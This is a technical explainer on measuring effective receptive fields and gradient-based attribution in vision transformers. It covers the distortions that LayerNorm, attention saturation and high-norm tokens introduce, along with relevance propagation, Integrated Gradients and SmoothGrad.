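
The recipe drops negative values because they would otherwise cancel positive ones. It doesn't scale the maps before averaging, and it fails for untrained models because $Y$ is computed after a LayerNorm.

In trained models, the maps have a strong peak on the target patch and weak sensitivity across the rest of the image, which is higher near the target than far from it. Residual connections help create the peak. The effective receptive field is wider in ViT-Large than in ViT-Base. It is also wider in Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to windows, than in the standard vision transformer, whose attention covers the whole image in every layer. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the parts of Swin that pass information between neighbouring patches, such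 as shifted windows and patch merging. The width of an effective receptive field therefore can't be inferred from the reach of a single attention layer.

To find out where the preference for nearby patches comes from, researchers replaced only the position embeddings in trained models with random values. Some of these models add an embedding to each token at the start, and others add to the attention scores a learned term that depends on the offset between two patches. In both kinds, nearby patches then contributed about as much as distant ones.

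Neighbouring patches often look alike, so attention could favour them on content alone. The experiment suggests that the preference depends on the position embeddings and little on this similarity. It does not show how a model trained without position embeddings would behave, because the altered networks had no training with random positions.

The learned offset terms support this account. Kim and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to these terms in each layer of a ViT-Base model of this type. In the first ten layers, the curve explained between 57% and 91% of the variance, with standard deviations of about 4 to 7 patches. In the last two layers, it explained almost none of the variance, so those layers had no clear preference for nearby patches.

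### Three measures of size

To compare ERFs, papers often reduce each map to a single number. Three measures are in use:

- **Area share.** Ding and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 with RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31 pixels wide. One finds the smallest central square that contains a given share of the total gradient, such as half, and reports its area as a fraction of the image.
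- **Spatial variance.** The study of transformers trained in simulated prenatal worlds scales the map to a sum of 1 and computes the average squared distance from its centre of mass.
- **Threshold count.** One counts the pixels or patches with a gradient above 1% of the maximum.

These three maps each have 25 patches and a sum of 100:

```
Haze                Block               Corners
2  2  2  2  2       0  0  0  0  0       10  0  0  0  10
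2  2  2  2  2       0 10 10 10  0        0  0  0  0   0
2  2 52  2  2       0 10 20 10  0        0  0 60  0   0
2  2  2  2  2       0 10 10 10  0        0  0  0  0   0
2  2  2  2  2       0  0  0  0  0       10  0  0  0  10
```

| Map | Central square with half the gradient | Spatial variance | Patches above 1% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 4% of the image | 2.0 | 25 |
| Block | 36% | 1.2 | 9 |
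| Corners | 4% | 3.2 | 5 |

Each measure ranks a different map as the widest. Block is widest by area share because a single patch holds half the gradient in each of the other two maps. Corners is widest by variance because variance squares the distances. Haze is widest by count because a patch with a value of 2 counts the same as one with a value of 52.

The ranking also depends on the settings. It reverses if the central square has to contain 99% of the gradient, because the square must then cover the whole image for Haze and Corners but still covers 36% of it for Block.

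Luo and colleagues use another threshold, counting pixels above 4.55% of the central value. They describe this as a radius of two standard deviations, but a Gaussian falls to that height at about 2.5. Their slopes are unaffected because the discrepancy is the same at every depth, but their sizes would not be comparable with sizes measured at two standard deviations.

Reporting the share of the gradient at each distance from the target preserves information that a single number loses. In Haze, the target has 52% of the gradient, the ring of eight patches around it has 16%, and the outer ring of sixteen has 32%. The figures are 20%, 80% and 0% for Block, and 60%, 0% and 40% for Corners. Any size measure also needs its value for a uniform map as a reference. For the square root of the spatial variance on a 14 by 14 grid, that value is 5.7 patch widths.

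### Recipes that do not match

Papers that propose new vision architectures often include a row of ERF maps. The recipes behind them differ at almost every step:

| Source | Output units | Output quantity | Sign rule | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Central patch after the final LayerNorm | Channel mean | Average colours, then drop negatives | A large image set |
| *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* | Central group of patches, for example 3 × 3, after each block | Mean over patches and channels | Absolute values | 29 frames of one object |
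| *VisionHOPE* | Central 2 × 2 features after the second block | Sum of positive activations | Drop negatives, then add colours | 50,000 photographs |

Such differences can lead to opposite descriptions of the same model. *VisionHOPE* describes the field of the transformer DeiT-S as concentrated around the centre, while Kong and colleagues, who map the response at the central pixel, find that DeiT's field covers the whole image. Both descriptions may be correct, because *VisionHOPE* takes its maps after the second of DeiT-S's 12 blocks, and the ERFs of vision transformers tend to widen with depth. A map from the second block shows how early a network spreads information, so it favours architectures that do so from the start.

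The same comparison includes ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Early in this network, the theoretical field is only a small window, so the map would be local whatever the network had learned. *VisionHOPE* also uses input images of 512 by 512 pixels, while the classification results are for 224 by 224. For DeiT-S, this raises the number of patches from 196 to 1,024, so its position embeddings have to be stretched to fit a larger grid than the one it was trained on.

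### Does a wider field make a better model?

*VisionHOPE* interprets the broad map of its network, P-VisionHOPE-S, as a sign of "stronger global perception". Kong and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the two-dimensional pattern of their network's field "may intuitively explain its superior expressiveness". In both cases, a reader who sees a wide or well-shaped map beside a high accuracy may conclude that one causes the other.

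*VisionHOPE* also reports ImageNet accuracy for four of the models it maps. Vim is a state-space network, which carries a running summary along the sequence of patches, and ViT³ trains a small inner model on each image while processing it.

| Model | Averaged map | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Concentrated around the centre | 79.8% |
| Vim-S | Strongly directional | 80.3% |
| ViT³-S | Concentrated around the centre | 81.6% |
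| P-VisionHOPE-S | Broad, with a clear centre | 82.3% |

The model with the broadest map is also the most accurate, but with four models this would happen by chance one time in four. DeiT-S and ViT³-S have similar maps, yet their accuracies differ by 1.8 points, more than twice the gap between ViT³-S and P-VisionHOPE-S.

Comparing versions of one network is more informative. In its original form, the Vision-TTT network of Kong and colleagues processes patches in one direction only, so a token cannot draw on later patches. Adding a backward pass raises accuracy from 75.6% to 77.5%. This is the best evidence here that wider reach helps, although the backward pass also adds 18% more parameters and 22% more computation. Adding a small two-dimensional convolution then produces the radial pattern that Kong and colleagues suggest may explain the network's quality. The convolution raises accuracy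 by only 0.2 points, so the pattern explains very little of the final accuracy, if any, and they report no repeated runs.

In a similar ablation, *VisionHOPE* reports 81.6% accuracy when its network scans the patches in one direction, 81.9% with two and 82.1% with four. Wider reach seems to help here too, but the one-directional version already beats DeiT-S by 1.8 points, even though DeiT-S has global attention in every layer. The paper does not map the ERFs of these variants, so the results link accuracy to the number of scans, not to a measured ERF.

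Results from other architectures also don't fit a simple rule. Khadka and Santosh (2026) cite the difficulty convolutional networks have with long-range dependencies as one motivation for their state-space network, *MFil-Mamba*. But they argue that scanning an image in several directions only reorders the same information, so they replace the extra directions with filtered copies of the image. Their smallest model reaches 83.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for VMamba-T, which scans in four directions. They changed other parts as well, so the gain may not come from the filters. *VisionHOPE* also reports accuracy for a version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt that keeps a single resolution throughout. Each of its layers mixes only nearby positions, yet it scores 79.7% at the small size and 82.0% at the base size, almost the same as DeiT's 79.8% and 81.8%.

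Favouring nearby patches can even improve a model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues did this from the start of training by adding a learnable bell-shaped bias to the attention scores. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.03 to 0.15 points in three models, which could be noise, but accuracy on a dataset of car models rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Luo and colleagues instead tried to widen the ERF of a convolutional network by giving larger initial weights to the edges of each kernel. Training was 30% faster in a few cases, but not consistently.

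These experiments suggest that a network may lose accuracy if it cannot reach part of the image, but that once it can reach the whole image, a wider ERF does not reliably help. ImageNet classification is a poor test of context because the object often fills much of the image. A stronger test would train several copies of one architecture that differ only in how far attention can reach, measure each copy's ERF the same way, and compare them on a task whose answer depends on distant patches.

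### Measuring a receptive field by replacing patches

One can also estimate a receptive field without gradients. For each image, one replaces patch $i$ with the patch at the same position in another photograph, runs the network again and records how far the output token moves:

$$p_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| y(x) - y(x^{(i)}) \big\|$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image with patch $i$ replaced, and the average runs over images and replacements. With one replacement per patch, 32 images take 6,304 forward passes, including those on the unaltered images, which is practical for a small model. Replacing patches suits a vision transformer because the seam around the replacement lies on the grid that the network uses to divide the image, whereas in a convolutional network the seam would act as an artificial edge.

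The result need not match a gradient map, even when the changes are tiny. For small random changes equally likely in every direction, the average squared movement of the output token is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which also counts changes in the token's direction. Real replacements are large, so they have effects that derivatives don't capture.

Replacing patches one at a time may still understate the role of context if many distant patches carry the same information. A variant replaces all patches beyond a given distance from the target at once and repeats this for several distances. It needs fewer than ten runs per image on a 14 by 14 grid and measures how much the output token changes when the distant part of the image is different, which is what most ERF figures are meant to show.

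## Distortions from layer normalisation, softmax attention and high-norm tokens

Averaging gradient maps over many images smooths out features peculiar to each image, but it does not remove distortions caused by the network's architecture. LayerNorm shrinks gradients at tokens whose activations have a large spread. When one token receives nearly all the attention weight, the part of the gradient that passes through the softmax nearly vanishes. In many large vision transformers, a few image tokens also develop much larger norms than the rest and lose much of the information about their original patch.

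### How LayerNorm shrinks the gradient

Take a token $x$ with $D$ channels, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of $D$ ones. Without gain, bias or the small constant $\epsilon$, LayerNorm returns $z = (x - \mu\mathbf{1})/\sigma$. A small change $\delta$ in the token has these effects:

1. The mean changes by $\mathbf{1}^\top\delta/D$, so the centred token $x - \mu\mathbf{1}$ changes by $\delta - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\delta/D$.
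2. The standard deviation changes by $z^\top\delta/D$, because only the part of $\delta$ along the centred token makes it longer or shorter.
3. By the quotient rule, $z$ changes by the change in the centred token minus $z$ times the change in $\sigma$, all divided by $\sigma$.

Together, these steps give the Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{D} - \frac{zz^\top}{D}\right)$$

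The bracket removes two perpendicular directions, $\mathbf{1}$ and $z$, and leaves all others unchanged. The matrix is symmetric, so the backward pass applies the same projection to the incoming gradient and then divides it by $\sigma$.

The token $x = \mu\mathbf{1} + \sigma z$ lies in the span of the two removed directions, so its dot product with its gradient through LayerNorm is zero for any upstream gradient.

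*KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Jacobian of LayerNorm with a learned gain can stretch a vector by at most the largest absolute gain divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the token's features. The paper is about training post-norm language models, which apply LayerNorm after the residual sum, so even the gradient on the residual path passes through it in every sublayer. In a pre-norm vision transformer, the residual path avoids LayerNorm, but an image token can affect the CLS token only through attention, which receives the normalised token. In a one-block map of the CLS token, every image token's gradient therefore contains the factor $1/\sigma$ for that token.

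Suppose two image tokens in ViT-Base point in the same direction and have lengths of 10 and 100, with a channel mean of zero. LayerNorm divides them by their standard deviations, 0.36 and 3.6, which produces the same vector. They therefore have the same key and value and receive the same attention, and removing either one would have the same effect on the sublayer's output. Yet the gradient at the shorter token is ten times as large. The map is correct about changes of a fixed size, since a perpendicular step of length 1 turns the short token by 5.7 degrees and the long one by 0.57. It is misleading if the reader takes brightness to mean how much each token contributes.

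If the gradient is measured several blocks earlier, the effect depends on how the token came to have a large norm. A block that multiplied the token by ten would also multiply the gradient by ten during backpropagation, cancelling the shrinkage. If a block instead added a long vector that depended little on the image, the gradient would stay small in the earlier layers too.

### Scaling the gradient by the token's length

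The correction for comparing layers, multiplying each gradient norm by the length of its token, also makes the two tokens in the example equally bright. Dunefsky and Cohan similarly correct the norms of gradients that have passed through LayerNorm in language models, multiplying each by an estimate of the norm of LayerNorm's input before comparing them. The standard deviation is a slightly better factor than the length, because a large channel mean makes a token longer without affecting LayerNorm's output.

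This repair assumes that how much a token can vary is proportional to its norm, so a token with ten times the norm can vary ten times as much. That is reasonable if the whole token changes with the image, but not if most of the norm comes from a part that is the same for every image.

### When attention saturates

Softmax saturation shrinks the part of an attention head's gradient that passes through the keys. For token $i$, this part contains the factor $a_i(v_i - o)$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ is the value and $o$ is the head output. If one token receives almost all the attention, $o$ nearly equals that token's value, so its factor is close to zero. The other tokens' factors are also close to zero because their attention weights are. The map then shows one bright patch and does not show that another patch could take over the attention.

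If attention is split between two tokens and the second has a weight of 0.001, the gradient of that weight with respect to the second token's score is about 0.001. Raising that score by 6.9 makes it equal to the first token's and increases the weight to 0.5, but extrapolating from the gradient gives an increase of only 0.007. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that, more generally, a small weight $a$ becomes large once the score has risen by about $\log(1/a)$. For a weight of 0.0001 the required rise is 9.2, only a third more than for 0.001, while the gradient is ten times smaller.

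The gradient through the keys can also vanish when several tokens share the attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to an attention score can be close to zero while the gradient with respect to the attention weight is large. This happens when the tokens that receive most of the weight have nearly the same effect on the output. For example, if two patches of sky have identical value vectors and a weight of 0.5 each, raising the score of one shifts weight to it from the other but leaves the attention output unchanged.

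The best evidence that saturation causes errors in practice comes from language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared two ways of finding the components that matter for a prediction. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and reruns the model. *Attribution patching* estimates the result by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components. In Pythia-12B, attribution patching badly underestimated the effects of many queries and keys, many of which changed the attention weights a lot when replaced.

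They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for the replaced query or key and multiplying the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes and removed most of the misses in that test. The same calculation could be added to a gradient map, but it requires a replacement for each patch and still relies on a linear approximation of the rest of the network.

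That assumption may be the larger problem. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the response of later layers rather than the nonlinearity at the replaced component. Its correction uses second derivatives and was tested by changing one token at a time. Kramár and colleagues also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers, so a small error in either makes an important component look irrelevant. To detect these components, they switch off the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

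Some evidence also suggests that saturation often matters little. *Whose Effect Is It?* swaps whole activations between inputs and reports that 90% of the effect remains when the attention weights are frozen. Swapping the whole activation did not move a score far enough to redirect attention, although a direction optimised for the purpose could. If image patches behave similarly, replacing a patch with one from another photograph will usually affect the output through the values. None of these studies tested this on a vision transformer.

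### Scores that should add up to the output

Many explanation methods are designed to satisfy *conservation*, meaning that the input scores add up to the output. *Gradient × input* multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to that input. For a linear function without a constant term, these products sum exactly to the output, so each can serve as that input's share, or *relevance*.

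Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that two parts of a transformer break this property. For LayerNorm, their Proposition 3.2 relates the total relevance $R$ before and after the layer:

$$R_{\text{before}} = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon + \sigma^2}\right) R_{\text{after}}$$

This is the Jacobian dot product that was zero when we ignored $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\sigma = 1$, one millionth of the relevance remains. Individual channels can still have large positive and negative scores, but they almost entirely cancel.

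In an attention head, relevance increases or decreases depending on the input. Proposition 3.1 considers a head whose output tokens $y_j$ are weighted averages of input tokens, with scores $q_{:j}$ before the softmax. For a model output $f$,

$$R_{\text{before}} = R_{\text{after}} + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. The value path alone conserves relevance. The key path adds one covariance, and the path through the query adds another. Ali and colleagues assume centred inputs to reach this form, but each of the two terms in their proof is already a covariance without that assumption.

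In the earlier example, three tokens with values ln 5, ln 3 and ln 2 give a head output of 1.273. Multiplying each token by its gradient gives scores of 1.076, 0.272 and 0.058, which total 1.406. The token that supplies the query adds 0.133, so the scores sum to 1.539, 21% more than the output being attributed.

In a small transformer that classifies handwritten digits cut into irregular regions, Ali and colleagues found that the summed scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output. Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants during the backward pass:

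```
a = softmax(q @ k.T / sqrt(d)).detach()
y = a @ v
sigma = (x.var(-1, correction=0, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
z = (x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)) / sigma.detach()
```

Neither change alters the result of the forward pass. With both, the scores sum to nearly the right total, apart from the share of the bias terms. Most of the practical gain came from the LayerNorm change. When Ali and colleagues restored the words of film reviews in order of relevance, the score rose from 0.847 to 0.907 with that change alone and to 0.908 with both.

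A gradient-norm map does not divide the output among the patches, so losing conservation is not in itself a fault. Restoring conservation by treating LayerNorm's standard deviation and the attention weights as constants would not correct the map. With a constant standard deviation, LayerNorm's Jacobian becomes $\frac{1}{\sigma}(I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/D)$, which restores the gradient along the token's own direction but still contains the factor $1/\sigma$. The shrinkage from this factor cancels only when the gradient is multiplied by the token. If the attention weights are also constant, the map of a single head shows only the attention weights divided by each token's standard deviation.

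### Relevance rules for attention and LayerNorm

Ali and colleagues built on *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a family of methods that redistribute the output score backwards, one layer at a time. Later methods, such as AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024), use different rules for the same layers. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) derives corrections for gradients in general. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends relevance propagation to vision transformers that reduce the resolution of their token grid in stages.

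| Method | Attention | LayerNorm | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Constant weights, so only the value path counts | Constant standard deviation | Ordinary gradient × input |
| AttnLRP | Relevance split equally between weights and values, then passed through the softmax | Constant standard deviation | Adjusted rules for products and activation functions |
| LibraGrad | Constant weights | Constant standard deviation | Constant gates in activation functions; half the gradient to each side of a product |
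| HiLRP | Constant weights | Constant standard deviation | Extra weight for positive contributions in linear and convolutional layers |

LibraGrad is based on the observation that gradient times input can differ from a function's value when the function contains products or quotients. At $x = 3$, $x \cdot x$ is 9, but its gradient times input is $6 \times 3 = 18$, because each factor receives full credit. The quotient $6x/(2x)$ is 3, but its gradient is zero, because the contributions of the numerator and denominator cancel. Halving the gradient of both factors in the product and holding the denominator constant in the quotient corrects these errors. Networks made of convolutions and ReLU units do not have this problem, as long as the bias terms also receive their share of the credit. Mehri and colleagues suggest that this is why gradient-based explanations worked better on older networks.

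The correction assumes that the parts held constant deserve no credit, so a patch gets none for its effect on the attention weights. In deletion tests on ViT-Base, LibraGrad raised the average score from 48.1 to 62.8 for a method that adds up relevance from all layers, but only from 37.0 to 38.1 for plain gradient × input. On X-ray images, it lowered the gradient × input score from 25.5 to 21.6, so the improvement is not as universal as the paper claims. These comparisons do not include gradient norms.

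AttnLRP keeps the key path, though at half strength. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts this with CP-LRP, the rule that sends no relevance through the attention weights. If $R_j$ is the relevance of attention weight $a_j$, the relevance of score $s_i$ under AttnLRP is

$$s_i\Big(a_i' \Big), \qquad a_i' = R_i - a_i\sum_j R_j .$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this rule from gradient × input and the ordinary derivative of the softmax. AttnLRP therefore does not fix saturation. When one attention weight is close to 1, its token has nearly all the relevance, so the difference is close to zero for every token.

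Nishankar and colleagues compared the two treatments of attention. The constant-weight version retained 82% of the relevance and the AttnLRP version 29%, but the AttnLRP version localised objects better on ViT-Base. They chose constant weights despite the less accurate localisation because they wanted the scores to decompose the prediction.

HiLRP covers new architectures by sorting their operations into four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. For instance, merging a 2 × 2 group of patches is a rearrangement followed by a linear map, often with a normalisation between them. No residual path bypasses this normalisation, so if it keeps its ordinary gradient, the relevance passed back through it sums to zero. HiLRP therefore stops the program if any normalisation runs without its rule.

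This failure is hard to see in a map. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five such networks without the missing rules, the scores summed to zero on four of them and to 3.08 times the output on Swin-B, yet the highest score fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images. Scores of 5, 1, −3 and −3, for example, sum to zero, but the largest still marks a clear location. A map can therefore show where an object is even when its scores don't measure how much each part of the image contributed.

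HiLRP's own pixel scores do not sum to the output either. Their totals range from 0.13 of the output on EfficientViT-B1 to 0.77 on Swin-B, partly because the rule for convolutions gives more weight to positive contributions. The size of this extra weight is a free setting that affects how the map looks and, on EfficientViT-B2, also the total. Conservation holds to machine precision only for the operations between tokens that the proofs cover.

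### Tokens that stop describing their patch

All these rules assume that a token's content comes from its position in the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found image tokens for which this is largely untrue. They were looking for the cause of isolated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. In its largest version, most final image tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, and these *high-norm tokens* coincided with the spots. That share would be four or five tokens on a grid of 196 patches.

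High-norm tokens become distinct from other tokens at about layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, they occur in the three largest. Other training methods produce them in smaller models too, including ViT-Base models trained with labels or captions, but the original DINO does not have them. The tokens tend to form at patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

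To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens:

| Task | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the token's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Reconstruct the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Classify the image, ImageNet | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| Classify the image, aircraft models | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

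High-norm tokens thus contain less information about their own patch and more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues propose that large networks learn to reuse redundant patches to store global information. The classifiers show that these tokens contain global information, but not that the network uses it.

They remove the high-norm image tokens by training the network with register tokens. One register is enough to remove the visible spots, but their final models use four. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead edits the activations of the neurons that create high-norm tokens, to imitate registers in a model trained without them.

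*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines high-norm tokens as the 2% with the largest norms in each model. This makes models easy to compare, but it also means that every model has high-norm tokens, even if none stand apart from the rest. Darcet and colleagues instead chose a norm cutoff of 150 because token norms in DINOv2 fall into two separate groups.

### Where the global information goes

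Registers clean up the attention map, but the map may then leave out most of what reaches the output. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) restricted the last attention layer of DINOv2 models with registers to either the image tokens or the registers. In the small and base models, the image tokens alone gave almost the same representation of a set of images as the full model. In the large and giant models, they did not, and classifiers given only their contribution performed poorly. For one image in the giant model, the image tokens' contribution was nearly perpendicular to the layer's full attention output (cosine −0.009).

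Models without registers can also bypass the image tokens. In the giant DINOv2 model without registers, the last layer's CLS token comes mainly from the residual path, so the network gathered most of the token's information in earlier layers. Lappe and Giese tested which tokens the model uses by blocking whole groups of them, but only in the last attention layer. By that layer, everything in the registers and the CLS token may have come from the image tokens.

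The high-norm tokens also look alike across images, but a few very large channels dominate this comparison. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann concluded in 2024 that the tokens do not depend on the image. Lappe and Giese found the same similarity in the giant model's highest-norm register, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across different images. LayerNorm's learned gain can shrink the dominant channels before attention, which leaves the ones that may vary with the image.

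### High-norm tokens on a gradient map

None of these studies measured gradient norms at high-norm tokens, so their brightness on a gradient map has to be inferred. Along the value path of one head, a token's gradient norm is proportional to its attention weight divided by its standard deviation. A token with ten times its neighbours' norm and five times their attention would be half as bright, but with thirty times their attention it would be three times as bright. High-norm tokens therefore need not be bright outliers on a gradient map, even where they are bright on an attention map.

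Multiplying by the token's length would undo the division and bring the attention spots back. It would probably also exaggerate the influence of these tokens. Suppose each one consists of a fixed vector plus a perpendicular part that differs independently from image to image. A cosine of 0.9989 then means that the changing part is only about 3% as long as the fixed part. Scaling by the full length allows for changes about thirty times as large as those the image produces. For such tokens, the unscaled gradient may be the better guide, and printing the token lengths beside the map shows whether the choice matters:

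```
sigma = x[1:].std(dim=1)                 # spread of each image token
print(sigma.median(), sigma.max())
scaled = r * sigma                       # compare with the unscaled r
```

Neither version solves the problem of position, which is worse for high-norm tokens. On a deep-layer map, a bright patch of sky may reflect information about an aircraft in the middle of the picture. Taking the gradient at the input to the first block avoids much of this problem, because no high-norm tokens have formed there and the backward pass traces the information through the later high-norm token to the patches that supplied it. If the sky is bright on the deep-layer map but dark on the first-block map, the bright patch probably marks where the network keeps the information rather than where it came from.

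Registers cause a similar problem. A gradient map of the image tokens entering the last block omits everything that reaches the CLS token through registers or the CLS token's own residual path, and dividing the map by its maximum makes even a small remaining contribution look strong. For a large model with registers, a map taken at an early layer is again safer, because gradients that pass through the registers continue back to the image.

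## Why sensitivity is not the same as use

Gradients can misrepresent how a network uses its inputs in any differentiable network, and LayerNorm and softmax add further distortions. Functions of two inputs are enough to show how, if each input stands for a patch and removing a patch means setting its input to zero.

### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose two patches each contain evidence for a class and the output cannot exceed 1:

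$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

At $a = b = 1$ the sum is 2, and the output stops rising once the sum reaches 1. A small change in either input leaves the sum above 1, so the gradient is zero and both patches are black on the map. Yet removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. This flattening is called *saturation*. A single ReLU, the common unit that sets negative values to zero, can produce it, because $f$ equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-input version to argue that gradients are unsuitable for attributing a prediction to its inputs.

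Removing one patch at a time misses the dependence too, because the output stays at 1 as long as either patch remains. The patches are *redundant*. Other simple functions produce different errors:

| Function | Input $(a, b)$ | Gradient | Change on removing $a$ | Change on removing $b$ | Change on removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $\max(a, b)$ | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
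| $\min(a, b)$ | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a + b$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

When the output is the maximum, patch $a$ is bright even though $b$ could replace it almost completely. When the output is the minimum, $b$ is black even though removing it reduces the output to zero. When the output is the plain sum, $b$ is as bright as $a$ even though $b$ contains nothing to remove.

Whether a network uses a patch therefore depends partly on which other patches are present. Gu and colleagues score a set of regions for sufficiency, by the network's response when only that set remains, and for necessity, by how much of the response disappears without it. The value $a$ alone is sufficient but not necessary in the capped sum, and necessary but not sufficient in the minimum. An image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and far too many larger sets to test them all. One of their two methods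 first tries coarse groups of neighbouring regions, singly and in pairs. The other samples sets of a fixed size and gradually favours regions that appear in the highest-scoring sets.

Redundancy also makes rankings less reliable across training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two patches contain the same evidence, two training runs may produce equally accurate networks that rely on different patches. A ranking must then change between runs, be wrong about one of the networks, or leave the pair unranked. Neighbouring image patches are often strongly correlated, so small differences in their brightness on a saliency map are poor evidence of what a network trained this way generally uses.

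### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues propose to fix saturation by looking at more than one input. *Integrated Gradients* starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each input has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

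In the capped sum, $a + b = 2t$ along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so each patch gets 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output. The method always has this property, called *completeness*.

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral to within 5%, and each point requires one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, and using more points if they don't. For a vision transformer, adding up the pixel scores within each patch gives one score per patch. These scores are signed and measure shares of the output change, so they are not comparable with gradient norms.

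The method depends on the baseline. For the capped sum at (1, 1), three baselines give three answers:

| Baseline $(a', b')$ | Output at baseline | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last baseline already saturates the function, so the path never leaves the flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own, which excludes this case. But they accept more than one baseline, including a black image and an image of random noise. With a black baseline, any pixel that is already black gets a score of zero, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. This happens even if the network uses that pixel, for example when it recognises a black cat partly by its fur.

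Even with a good baseline, attribution methods can divide credit differently between inputs that work together. For $\min(a, b)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), $a$ is the smaller input along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and gives $b$ a score of 0. The plain gradient gives the same scores, although the output depends on both inputs. Another method from the theory of cost sharing averages over the orders in which the inputs can switch from baseline to actual value, and gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

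### Gradient noise and SmoothGrad

Saturation hides patches that matter. A fast oscillation has the opposite effect, as in this function:

$$f(a, b) = a + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000\, b)$$

At $b = 0$ the gradient is (1, 10), so patch $b$ is ten times as bright as patch $a$. But changing $b$ from 0 to any other value changes the output by at most 0.001, while raising $a$ by 1 raises the output by 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use a function like this to show that two networks with almost the same loss can have very different loss gradients. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change each derivative by $m\epsilon$. They add that even slight noise can dominate the small loss gradients of confidently classified images.

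SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the image with random noise added. Nishankar and colleagues write it as

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F_c(x + \eta_i)}{\partial x}, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $F_c$ is the score of class $c$. With enough copies, this gives the gradient of a blurred version of the function. For the oscillation, blurring multiplies the slope of 10 by $e^{-(10{,}000\,\sigma)^2/2}$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.0001$ leaves a slope of 6.1, and $\sigma = 0.0003$ leaves only 0.11. The right noise level depends on how fast the function oscillates, which the user usually does not know.

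The average also needs enough copies. Once the noise is large enough to spread over many oscillations, the slope with respect to $b$ takes effectively random values between −10 and 10. The average of these values over 50 copies still has a typical size of 1.0, as large as the gradient with respect to $a$. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. For a token map, the averaging must also come before the norm, because the average norm for $b$ would otherwise stay near 6.4 with any number of copies.

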